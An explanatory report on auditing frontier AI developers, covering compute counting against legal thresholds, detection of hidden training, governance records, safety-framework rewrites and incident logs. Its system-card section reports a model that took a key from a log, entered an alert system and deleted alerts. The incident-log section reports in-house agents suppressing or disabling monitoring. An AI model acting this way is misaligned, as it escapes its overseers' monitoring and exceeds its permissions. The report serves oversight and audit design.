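The rule on counting discarded samples of synthetic data, which is training data generated by an AI model, can decide whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose training a model takes 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding the compute used to generate its synthetic data. A model with 100 billion parameters generated 10 trillion tokens of that data, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the whole batch took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the kept tenth took 2 × 10²³. The correct total includes the whole batch and is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. A developer that counted only the samples it kept would report 8.7 × 10²⁴, which is under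 it.

This part of the count is also hard to check. Erben and colleagues point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. She would need the records of the job that generated the text.

New York originally planned to cover models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped this rule and follows California's definition. Europe also doesn't count the compute used to train the original model toward the distilled model's total, so a small model could stay below the threshold while inheriting much of the ability of a model above it.

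Developers can also count the compute for a merged model in different ways. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, adding their compute gives 10²⁶ FLOP, while taking the largest gives 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues recommended taking the largest, but under the guidelines, developers should include the compute behind the combined weights. Two honest counts can therefore differ tenfold, which is more than most of the measurement errors discussed below.

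The EU has a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

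### A smaller model is not a false report

A company that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP might cut its training data to use only 9 × 10²⁵. If it reports 9 × 10²⁵, the report is accurate, even if the company made the cut only to avoid the law. Importers in the Philippines who split their shipments to stay under the inspection limit responded to the same kind of incentive. But if a company leaves out a reinforcement learning run that took place, its count is false.

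An auditor can correct a false compute count but can't object to a model that is small enough to fall below the threshold. If legislators think too many dangerous models fall below it, they have to lower the threshold or use another test. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute gives developers a reason to design models that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. They also expect more capable models to fall below any fixed threshold over time, because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute.

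California's definition doesn't settle whether a developer must count a training run that it abandoned halfway, so a developer that leaves one out may simply have read the law differently. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and methods, which would help an auditor in such cases. If the developer recorded at the time that it was excluding the run, and why, the auditor can dispute its reading of the law without suspecting concealment.

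### How precise a hardware check can be

An auditor might know that a developer used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.73 × 10²⁶ operations. The total is 5.2 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 8.6 × 10²⁵ at 50%. At 60%, the top of the usual range, it is 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over California's threshold.

If these chips trained the hypothetical model, they must have averaged 52% of their peak speed to perform 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that claimed 35% could report 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and an auditor who knew only how many chips ran and for how many days would have no good reason to reject the lower figure.

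A log of training speed would settle the matter. Processing 30 trillion tokens in 100 days means processing about 3.5 million tokens per second. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 500 billion parameters would need 1.04 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 52% of the peak. To defend its lower figure, the developer would then have to falsify the size of the model, the amount of data or the log.

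Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both calculations and compare them. This would catch gross errors, but the tolerances are wide. They cite earlier research in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two, and suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, partly because a developer may have to estimate its compute before training ends. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore be within the margin even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold.

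The two counts can differ without any misreporting. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP while the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The EU guidelines exclude this repeated work, so the correct figure to report in the EU would be the lower one.

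None of these tests would catch the reinforcement learning omitted in the invented case. The true total is only 20% above the reported 9 × 10²⁵, and both methods would confirm the reported figure for the initial run. A list of jobs would reveal the omission, because at 30% utilisation the reinforcement learning would have occupied all 20,000 chips for another 35 days. The auditor would probably learn more by asking what the chips did in those 35 days than by measuring the initial run more exactly.

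### Who holds the records

An auditor can reconcile a count with several other records, some of which the developer doesn't control.

| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and workload data | Cloud company | How many chips the developer rented, and for how long | Less independent if the developer owns the cloud company |
| Chip sales and inventories | Chip sellers, data centre owners | The most compute that was possible | Doesn't show how anyone used the chips |
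| Electricity use | Utility, data centre operator | Roughly how long the chips were busy | Doesn't show what they were computing |
| Job and utilisation logs | Developer, sometimes the cloud company | Which runs took place and how efficiently | The developer may be able to edit them |
| Model design and token counts | Developer | The calculation from parameters and tokens | Commercially sensitive |

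Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing. Erben and colleagues think using it is technically feasible but legally harder. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments or companies to cooperate. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for the data as proof of compliance.

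The AI Office can demand documents directly from developers, and every developer of a general-purpose model, whatever its size, must record its training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. Comparing these figures can expose a careless false report, but the developer supplies all of them and could make them consistent with each other.

A utility's electricity records would be more independent. If each chip in the example draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, 100 days of training uses 48 million kilowatt-hours, and another 35 days would bring the total to about 65 million. An auditor who saw the larger number could ask about the difference, but the developer might reply that the chips had been serving customers. To check that answer, the auditor would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing.

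Full logs might be too large to be useful. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails roughly every 30 minutes, so individual records would be full of interruptions and replacements. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the number of chips, utilisation and total running time. An auditor could still ask for the full records of a few randomly chosen days and check whether they match the averages.

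### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can apply the hardware formula to public information, but the result is often too imprecise to settle a legal question. Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test case because Meta disclosed enough to calculate its training compute.

Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training runs for the most advanced models usually last two to four months. An outsider who knew only this, and assumed 20% to 60% utilisation, would put the compute between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. This range contains the right answer, 3.8 × 10²⁵, and is entirely above Europe's threshold, but its upper end is six times its lower end. For GPT-4, which reportedly used about 25,000 older chips, the same assumptions give a range of roughly 8 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵. The threshold falls within that range, so the outsider couldn't tell whether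 GPT-4 was above it.

Epoch AI keeps a database of models' training compute and also tracks AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. But the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the chips. Outsiders therefore have a fairly good idea of how much computing power the large companies own, but know much less about where it is. They can't tell from either figure how much of it was used for a particular model.

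A model's performance gives another rough estimate of its training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The developer may have underreported the compute, but it may also have found a better training method, as developers often do, so an unusually good result justifies little more than a request for records.

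### Telling training from other work

A false account of what chips are doing can distort the count far more than a wrong utilisation figure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference (running finished models) and 20% for training, when the whole facility is training one model. The developer's count would be a fifth of the true figure.

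Researchers have made progress on detecting hidden training in 2026, mostly on single chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that chips already produce, such as power and temperature. The method was tested on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning. It was about 98% accurate on average but caught only 43% of the hardest disguised cases. The readings come from the operator's own software, which an auditor would have to trust.

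Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an outside sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy. They tested the method on models that were not used to develop it, which makes the result more convincing.

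*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that was trained only on declared work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used only one chip, running a model with 168 million parameters, about 3,000 times smaller than the invented model above.

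The monitor's accuracy also depends on the recordings it learned from. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised the alarm during almost all idle time, a mistake anyone would have noticed. When the recordings contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. An auditor can test for some of these failures, though not all, by running training that she knows about and checking whether the monitor flags it, much like a backcheck.

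Auditors will rarely be able to put a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for training in the power use of a whole facility. Large training runs alternate about once a second between intense calculation and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results. In entirely simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%, but other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off. In small-scale training, the most effective way to disguise a run required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result.

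These methods can show whether training took place, but not how much. They might also struggle to detect the missing run in the invented case, which used reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which is also what it does when serving customers. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning among their training runs, so it isn't clear that their methods would detect it.

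### Measuring the total

A power meter is much worse at measuring the amount of computing than at identifying its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy an Nvidia A100 chip needed for one operation varied about 25-fold with the kind of calculation, so the same energy use can correspond to very different amounts of compute.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading couldn't rule out, as a share of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. The worst case was 116%, which is possible because chips run some formats faster than others. The real gap may be smaller than this upper bound, but the group also constructed a case in which at least 41% stayed hidden. With the most additional checks, including re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%.

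Even 5.9%, if it applied to the 20,000 chips in the example, would leave an auditor unable to rule out about 1.0 × 10²⁵ hidden operations in 100 days, enough to train a model at Europe's threshold. The measurements come from an older chip and assume a perfect meter, so the figure will differ elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that a small share of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error of a verification method, especially one that uses physical sensors.

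Compute accounting starts instead from the total number of operations the chips could have performed. The auditor subtracts each use she has verified and examines what remains. If she can confirm that 60% of the example cluster's capacity went to customers and 30% to declared training, the remaining 10% is 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is still enough to train an undeclared model above the European threshold, so she would have to keep checking. She would also have to allow for time when the chips were idle or waiting.

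Verifying the customers' share may take fairly little compute. An auditor can re-run a random sample of requests and check that the answers exactly match the recorded ones. If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one false record. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that, for a service with the traffic of OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, the checks would use about 0.001% of daily compute, or 0.16% on a pessimistic estimate.

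### Chips that keep their own count

Future chips could make much of this reconstruction unnecessary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips produce signed measurements of the compute used in a training run, which developers could use to report whether they had crossed a threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more detailed design, in which a processor beside each chip would attach a receipt to every intermediate result. An auditor could then add up the receipts from the randomly initialized model to the finished one.

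These are designs, unlike the power experiments, which produced measurements. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say that the secure monitoring software and tamper-resistant connections needed to trust a chip's own readings don't exist yet. Older chips without them would remain in use for years, so auditors would still need job lists and bills.

Receipts would also have to follow the legal definition of training compute. The European definition includes the compute used to generate synthetic samples that the developer later threw away, but excludes repeated calculations. A receipt that traces only what went into the finished model might leave out the discarded samples and include the repeated calculations.

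## Governance records: safety decisions, framework changes and incident logs

An auditor can compare a compute figure with an electricity bill, but has no similar physical measurement to show whether an executive read a risk report before approving a release. To check that, the auditor depends on governance records such as sign-offs, board papers and incident logs. The developer writes nearly all of these itself, often knowing what an auditor will look for.

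Audits of internal controls consist largely of reading governance records. A control is a step that should prevent or catch a mistake, such as a rule that two senior staff must approve every release. Suppose a developer released 40 new or updated models last year, and the auditor finds two signatures dated before the release for 38 of them. She can report that the control operated 95% of the time, but she can't tell from a signature how long the approver spent on the evidence. If the approvers never rejected a release, the signed forms would look the same whether every model was safe or approval was a formality.

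### One release, from test result to board paper

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 is publicly documented in unusual detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke into 12 of 15 simulated computer networks (80%), compared with about 53% for its predecessor. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI therefore treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

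Staff then wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which the company's Safety Advisory Group used to conclude that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. The public received a summary without details that might help attackers.

A short record of these tests can leave out a lot. A "pass" on a simulated network meant at least one success in 16 attempts, so it could describe a model that succeeded once or every time. In a scenario about evading detection, the model set off too many alerts and was blocked. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model failed, and the table records the result as "fail". OpenAI described the episode in the text, but a file containing only final results would have omitted that the model broke into the alert system and deleted the alerts.

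OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 problems in a test of attacks on web applications, citing infrastructure difficulties. An auditor would want a note identifying the six it dropped, preferably written before anyone knew the score.

All of this may have been condensed into a single sentence by the time a release reaches a company's board. The weaknesses below could occur at any developer and are not claims about OpenAI.

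| Record | How it could mislead | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Missing: the team deletes runs that it abandoned | Job logs that list every run |
| Risk report | Vague: "risk remains acceptable", with no figure or threshold | The test results and the framework's wording |
| Sign-off | Written afterwards: somebody fills in the form a week after launch and backdates it | The file's history and the time of release |
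| Board paper | Incomplete: it gives the conclusion but omits two reviewers' objections | The full risk report and the reviewers' comments |
| Published version | Redacted: the company removes a paragraph on security grounds that is also embarrassing | The original text |

A late record can still be accurate. If an executive approves a release by phone on Monday and completes the form on Friday, the record is accurate as long as she dates it Friday and notes the call. Dating it Monday would misreport when she made the record, even though she did approve the release that day.

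### Comply, misrecord or promise less

A developer that is falling short of its own framework can respond to an audit by doing the work it promised, recording work it didn't do, or rewriting the framework so that it requires less.

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to spend 200 hours attacking a model's safeguards, but falls short. Completing the remaining hours would delay the launch, which would cost $3 million. Rewriting the promise would cost $2 million in bad publicity, and a false record would cost $20 million if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the false record costs $1 million on average and is the cheapest option. If an audit raises that chance to 40%, the average cost rises to $8 million, so the company rewrites its promise instead. The audit prevents a false record, but the model gets no more testing. The company would finish the testing only if rewriting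 the promise cost more than $3 million, perhaps because customers objected, or if the law set a minimum number of hours.

Rewriting a framework is a lawful adjustment, not misconduct, as long as the company publishes the change and doesn't pretend that the new promise applied earlier. It doesn't affect the displacement ratio, because no false report appears in another channel. Someone who judged the audit by the accuracy of the company's reports would call it a success, and would see what the public had lost only by reading the old framework.

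### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The most prominent rewrite so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first published in 2023, with version 3.0. The new version dropped Anthropic's description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards.

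*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes several other changes. Anthropic no longer promises to protect its models from theft by a hostile state, and instead recommends that protection for the whole industry. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make the case, though it kept the safeguards it already had in place.

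Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
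- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to build alone.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. That option would have been worse for auditors, because the promise would have sounded as strong as before, Anthropic would have passed every check, and outsiders would have had less reason to notice the change.

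Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise can therefore lead a company to describe its models less honestly. Without the commitment to pause, Anthropic has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, but the admission also obliges it to do less.

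Critics reply that Anthropic had let people rely on the old promise. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online essay defending the change, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, but Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression that the pause was binding and didn't correct it.

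The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that people should judge changes on their merits, and that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons but not hard to make any change at all. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

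Anthropic has added some records that an auditor could use. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it went ahead with development and release. The reports also cover in-house models that it thinks pose significant additional risks. A third party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. But Anthropic calls the goals in its new safety roadmap "no hard commitments", so missing one wouldn't be a breach. Anthropic must get an outside review of redactions only if it considers the report significantly redacted and the model passes a very high capability threshold.

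There is little evidence that auditing caused this rewrite. No law required an audit at the time, and Anthropic's stated reasons concern its competitors, its tests and politics. California's SB 53 had made published frameworks enforceable a few weeks earlier, but Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A state auditor might therefore never check the promises that the critics care about most.

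### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. Within a week of its release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had rated the model High and apparently released it without these safeguards.

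OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said the model hadn't shown this autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

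Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for working autonomously.

OpenAI's system card gives the critics some support. In it, OpenAI says the results on the simulated networks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model could have improved without reaching the level at which OpenAI thinks the safeguards become necessary. Because there is no agreed way to measure that level, an outsider can't say which side is right.

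The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public finding or penalty.

An auditor with access to the records could probably learn more. If a memo from 2025 contains OpenAI's interpretation of the framework, the company was applying a rule it already had. If the interpretation first appears in the week of the launch, the company effectively rewrote the framework when it needed a different rule, though the staff involved might have sincerely believed they were explaining what the rule had always meant. Drafts of the framework and minutes of the advisory group's discussion would be better evidence than the completed sign-off, which would look the same in both cases.

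### Incident logs under investigation

Investigators' demands after the Hugging Face breach suggest which records matter when something goes wrong. In August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). These included records of earlier unauthorised intrusions by its models, its policies for safe testing, and any complaints or recommendations from people who wanted stronger safeguards. The attorneys general warned that a court could impose sanctions if the material disappeared.

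California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its November lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents. The state also accuses the company of withholding the full list of incidents it knows about, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

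No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to share information.

The number of incidents is uncertain. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. METR's report on four companies documented 44, but the two figures are not comparable because developers and evaluators have no common rule for what counts as an incident.

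A log can also be incomplete when no person has hidden anything. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If no alert reaches staff, nobody logs the incident, and an auditor who checks every entry will find nothing wrong. OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would help companies detect incidents they would otherwise fail to report.

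An auditor could estimate how many incidents are missing from the log by staging harmless ones and counting how many reach it. If she stages 20 and finds 12, the log captures about 60% of incidents, so 30 real incidents in the log would suggest roughly 50 took place. This estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to notice than staged ones, which is likely when an agent is trying to avoid detection.

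### Protecting records and the people who know the truth

A developer can make backdating difficult by creating records automatically and storing copies that its staff can't edit. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and give the code to an outsider the same day. An auditor can later recompute the code to check whether she has the original document, but this won't tell her whether the original was true.

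Anthropic's roadmap includes a goal of keeping comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities. The company plans to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company. The records would be more useful to an auditor if some copies were outside Anthropic's control.

Ecuador's tax notices provide the closest quantitative evidence on the value of independent records. Firms that corrected their returns reported far more of their missing revenue when the tax office told them the figure from its own records, but they still offset it by claiming extra costs.

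An internal audit team can examine more than an outsider usually sees. Its members work for the company but report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that assurance at AI developers yet extended to governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. They consider governance audits relatively cheap because established methods exist and decision-making structures change slowly, whereas tests of models are expensive and go out of date quickly.

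The speed of development is still a problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, some of them many months old. An internal team could review each decision while the people involved still remembered it, but it might struggle to be independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Gomez and colleagues therefore discuss combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists.

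Internal checks also need authority. At the credit rating agency described earlier, the internal monitoring team made better judgments, but these didn't help investors much, presumably because the team couldn't overrule the one that produced ratings for clients.

Boards are supposed to provide that authority. The White House Accord calls for a board committee to oversee auditors' reports, and Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive the full text even when the public gets a redacted version. The EU's code of practice also has developers report to the board, or an equivalent body, on whether their risk management is adequate. At Anthropic, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. A committee that relies on management's summaries could still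 approve a bad decision in good faith. Directors would learn more by meeting the auditors without executives present and asking what the company had refused to show them.

Employees can expose a false record even when the documents show no flaw, because some of them saw what happened. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with many of its staff and has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy. Suppose each employee who reads a false report has a 2% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with five readers and about 64% with 50. These figures assume that employees decide independently, and would be lower if they all feared the same manager.

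Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* says SB 53 includes "robust whistleblower protections". The 15 attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. These protections matter more at AI developers than at most companies because so few outsiders can see the evidence. But employees might speak up less after an audit if they assumed, as villagers in the Indonesian road experiment may have, that the auditors would find any problems.

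Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these protections would reduce misreporting at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues compare possible designs but don't estimate their effects, so the case for the protections rests on reasoning and on evidence from quite different organisations.

### Do document audits reward paperwork?

Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". An auditor who has three weeks and a list of required documents will naturally check whether the documents exist. A company with a careless safety team and an excellent compliance department could do better in such an audit than one with a careful safety team and a poor compliance department. Safety staff might also spend time polishing forms instead of testing models, as the theory of multitasking predicts.

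People can also write less candidly when they expect outsiders to read their documents. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve every concern or recommendation about stronger safeguards for testing. An engineer who knows this might raise her next concern by phone, perhaps on a lawyer's advice. The file would then contain fewer warnings, and the decisions would look safer than they were.

A common argument for keeping records is that investigators need them even if the first auditor reads them badly. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The incidents of 2026 support this argument, since Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered some of their agents' break-ins only by reviewing old records.

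In both cases, though, the useful evidence came from automatic computer logs, not from forms filled in for an auditor. This suggests that the objection is strongest against audits that demand more written assurances, and much weaker against audits that require developers to keep raw logs. An auditor can limit the problem by investigating an event before reading the form about it. For example, she could pick a release at random, trace it through the logs and messages, interview an engineer who opposed it, and only then read the sign-off.

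## Designing audits against displacement, and measuring whether they work

An auditor who traces a release from the logs to the sign-off may well find a false record about it. But a developer that knows she looks only at releases can still give a misleading account of how it uses its models in-house. To prevent displacement, an audit also has to make misreporting in other areas riskier, which takes money, access and skilled staff.

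### Covering the alternatives

Since misreporting tends to move between reports that support the same conclusion, the obvious remedy is to audit the whole company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of auditing too narrowly. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled but never look at a riskier research model or a version built for one customer. Readers may then assume the finding applies to the whole company.

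Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit on their scale would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit about $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A large developer can easily afford this, so the time of auditors and of the staff who answer their questions is probably scarcer than money.

An auditor who can't cover every channel can choose channels at random. If she has time for only two of the five and always picks evaluation results and training compute, the developer can misreport in the other three without much risk. A random draw gives every channel a 40% chance of inspection. She has to make the draw after the developer files its reports, or the developer would know which three channels were safe.

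Random inspection can also spread an audit too thinly. The developer in the earlier example gains $20 million from a misreport and loses $60 million if it is punished. With a 40% chance of inspection and certain punishment afterwards, the expected loss is $24 million, enough to deter it. But if finding the problem, reporting it and acting on the report each have an 80% chance of happening, the expected loss falls to $12.3 million, and misreporting is profitable in all five channels. Inspecting the same two channels every year would at least have deterred misreporting in those two.

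Illinois's fines are far too low to make up for this, so an auditor there might do better to check every channel lightly and use the draw only to decide where to look more closely.

High stakes also make displacement more likely. The remedy is to inspect more often when the developer has most to gain, such as just before a major release. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviews triggered by releases and incidents, with a full assessment of slower-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. But a review before a launch can delay it, and the prospect of delay gives the developer another reason to hide a bad result.

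Auditors alone can't do much about loose wording. A regulator would have to require specific figures, and developers would then have to reveal more to the regulator, though not necessarily to the public.

### Reconciling 100 units of chip time

Reconciliation means comparing reports from different channels that should agree. Suppose a developer's cloud bills show that it used 100 units of chip-hours last quarter, but its own reports account for only 82.

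| Reported use | Chip-hours (units) |
|---|---|
| Training | 38 |
| Testing | 6 |
| Internal use | 9 |
| Customer service | 29 |
| Total reported | 82 |
| Gap | 18 |

The gap proves that the reports don't explain everything the developer paid for, but not that any of them is false. Brundage and colleagues say that such gaps could mean a company doesn't fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead auditors.

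The 18-unit gap is large enough to matter, though. If all 18 units were internal use, the true internal-use figure would be 27, three times the reported 9. If they were all training, the true training figure would be 56, 47% more than the reported 38, which might take a model over a compute threshold.

| Possible explanation | What could confirm it | Would a report be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips were idle or under repair | Utilisation logs, electricity records | No |
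| Staff abandoned some experiments | The list of jobs | Not if the rules leave these out |
| Staff recorded in-house agents' work as "research" | Access logs, records of code changes | Probably, for internal use |
| The developer trained an undeclared model | Job schedules, saved copies of the model | Yes, if the rules required a report |
| The cloud company billed for chips it never supplied | Delivery and activation records | No |

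Suppose the auditor asks for the logs. They show that chips were idle or under repair for 9 units and that abandoned experiments used another 4. The research team had recorded the remaining 5 units as research, but they went to AI agents that wrote code for the company. Internal use was therefore 14 units, and the developer had left out more than a third of it. This is a misreport, but the auditor would still have to find out why the team chose that label before calling it concealment.

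A gap of zero would also not rule out misreporting, because the total would stay the same if the developer recorded 10 units of internal use as customer service. The auditor should therefore check each line against independent evidence, for example by comparing customer service with the usage customers paid for. Before she sees the figures, she should also decide how large a gap she will tolerate, because almost any gap can seem reasonable to someone who wants to finish the audit.

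Reconciliation is easy only when good records exist. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to take many claims about compute on trust.

### Checking and paying the auditor

None of these remedies will help if the auditor finds a gap and leaves it out of her report. Gujarat's reform addressed this through backchecks, random assignment and central payment, and each has a possible counterpart in AI auditing.

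Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It could have a separate auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If an audit costs $1 million and the body repeats one in five, these backchecks would add an average of $200,000 per audit. They would also expose the developer's secrets to a second team.

The group also suggests measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would be useful for judgments that no instrument can settle, although two auditors with the same training may agree because they make the same mistake.

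Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that a developer can influence its assessors through fees, shares they own in the company, or the prospect of a later job there. A payment pool removes only the dependence on fees, so it would also need rules on shareholdings and job changes. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let specialists who own shares take part if they disclose their holdings, because excluding them all could leave too few experts.

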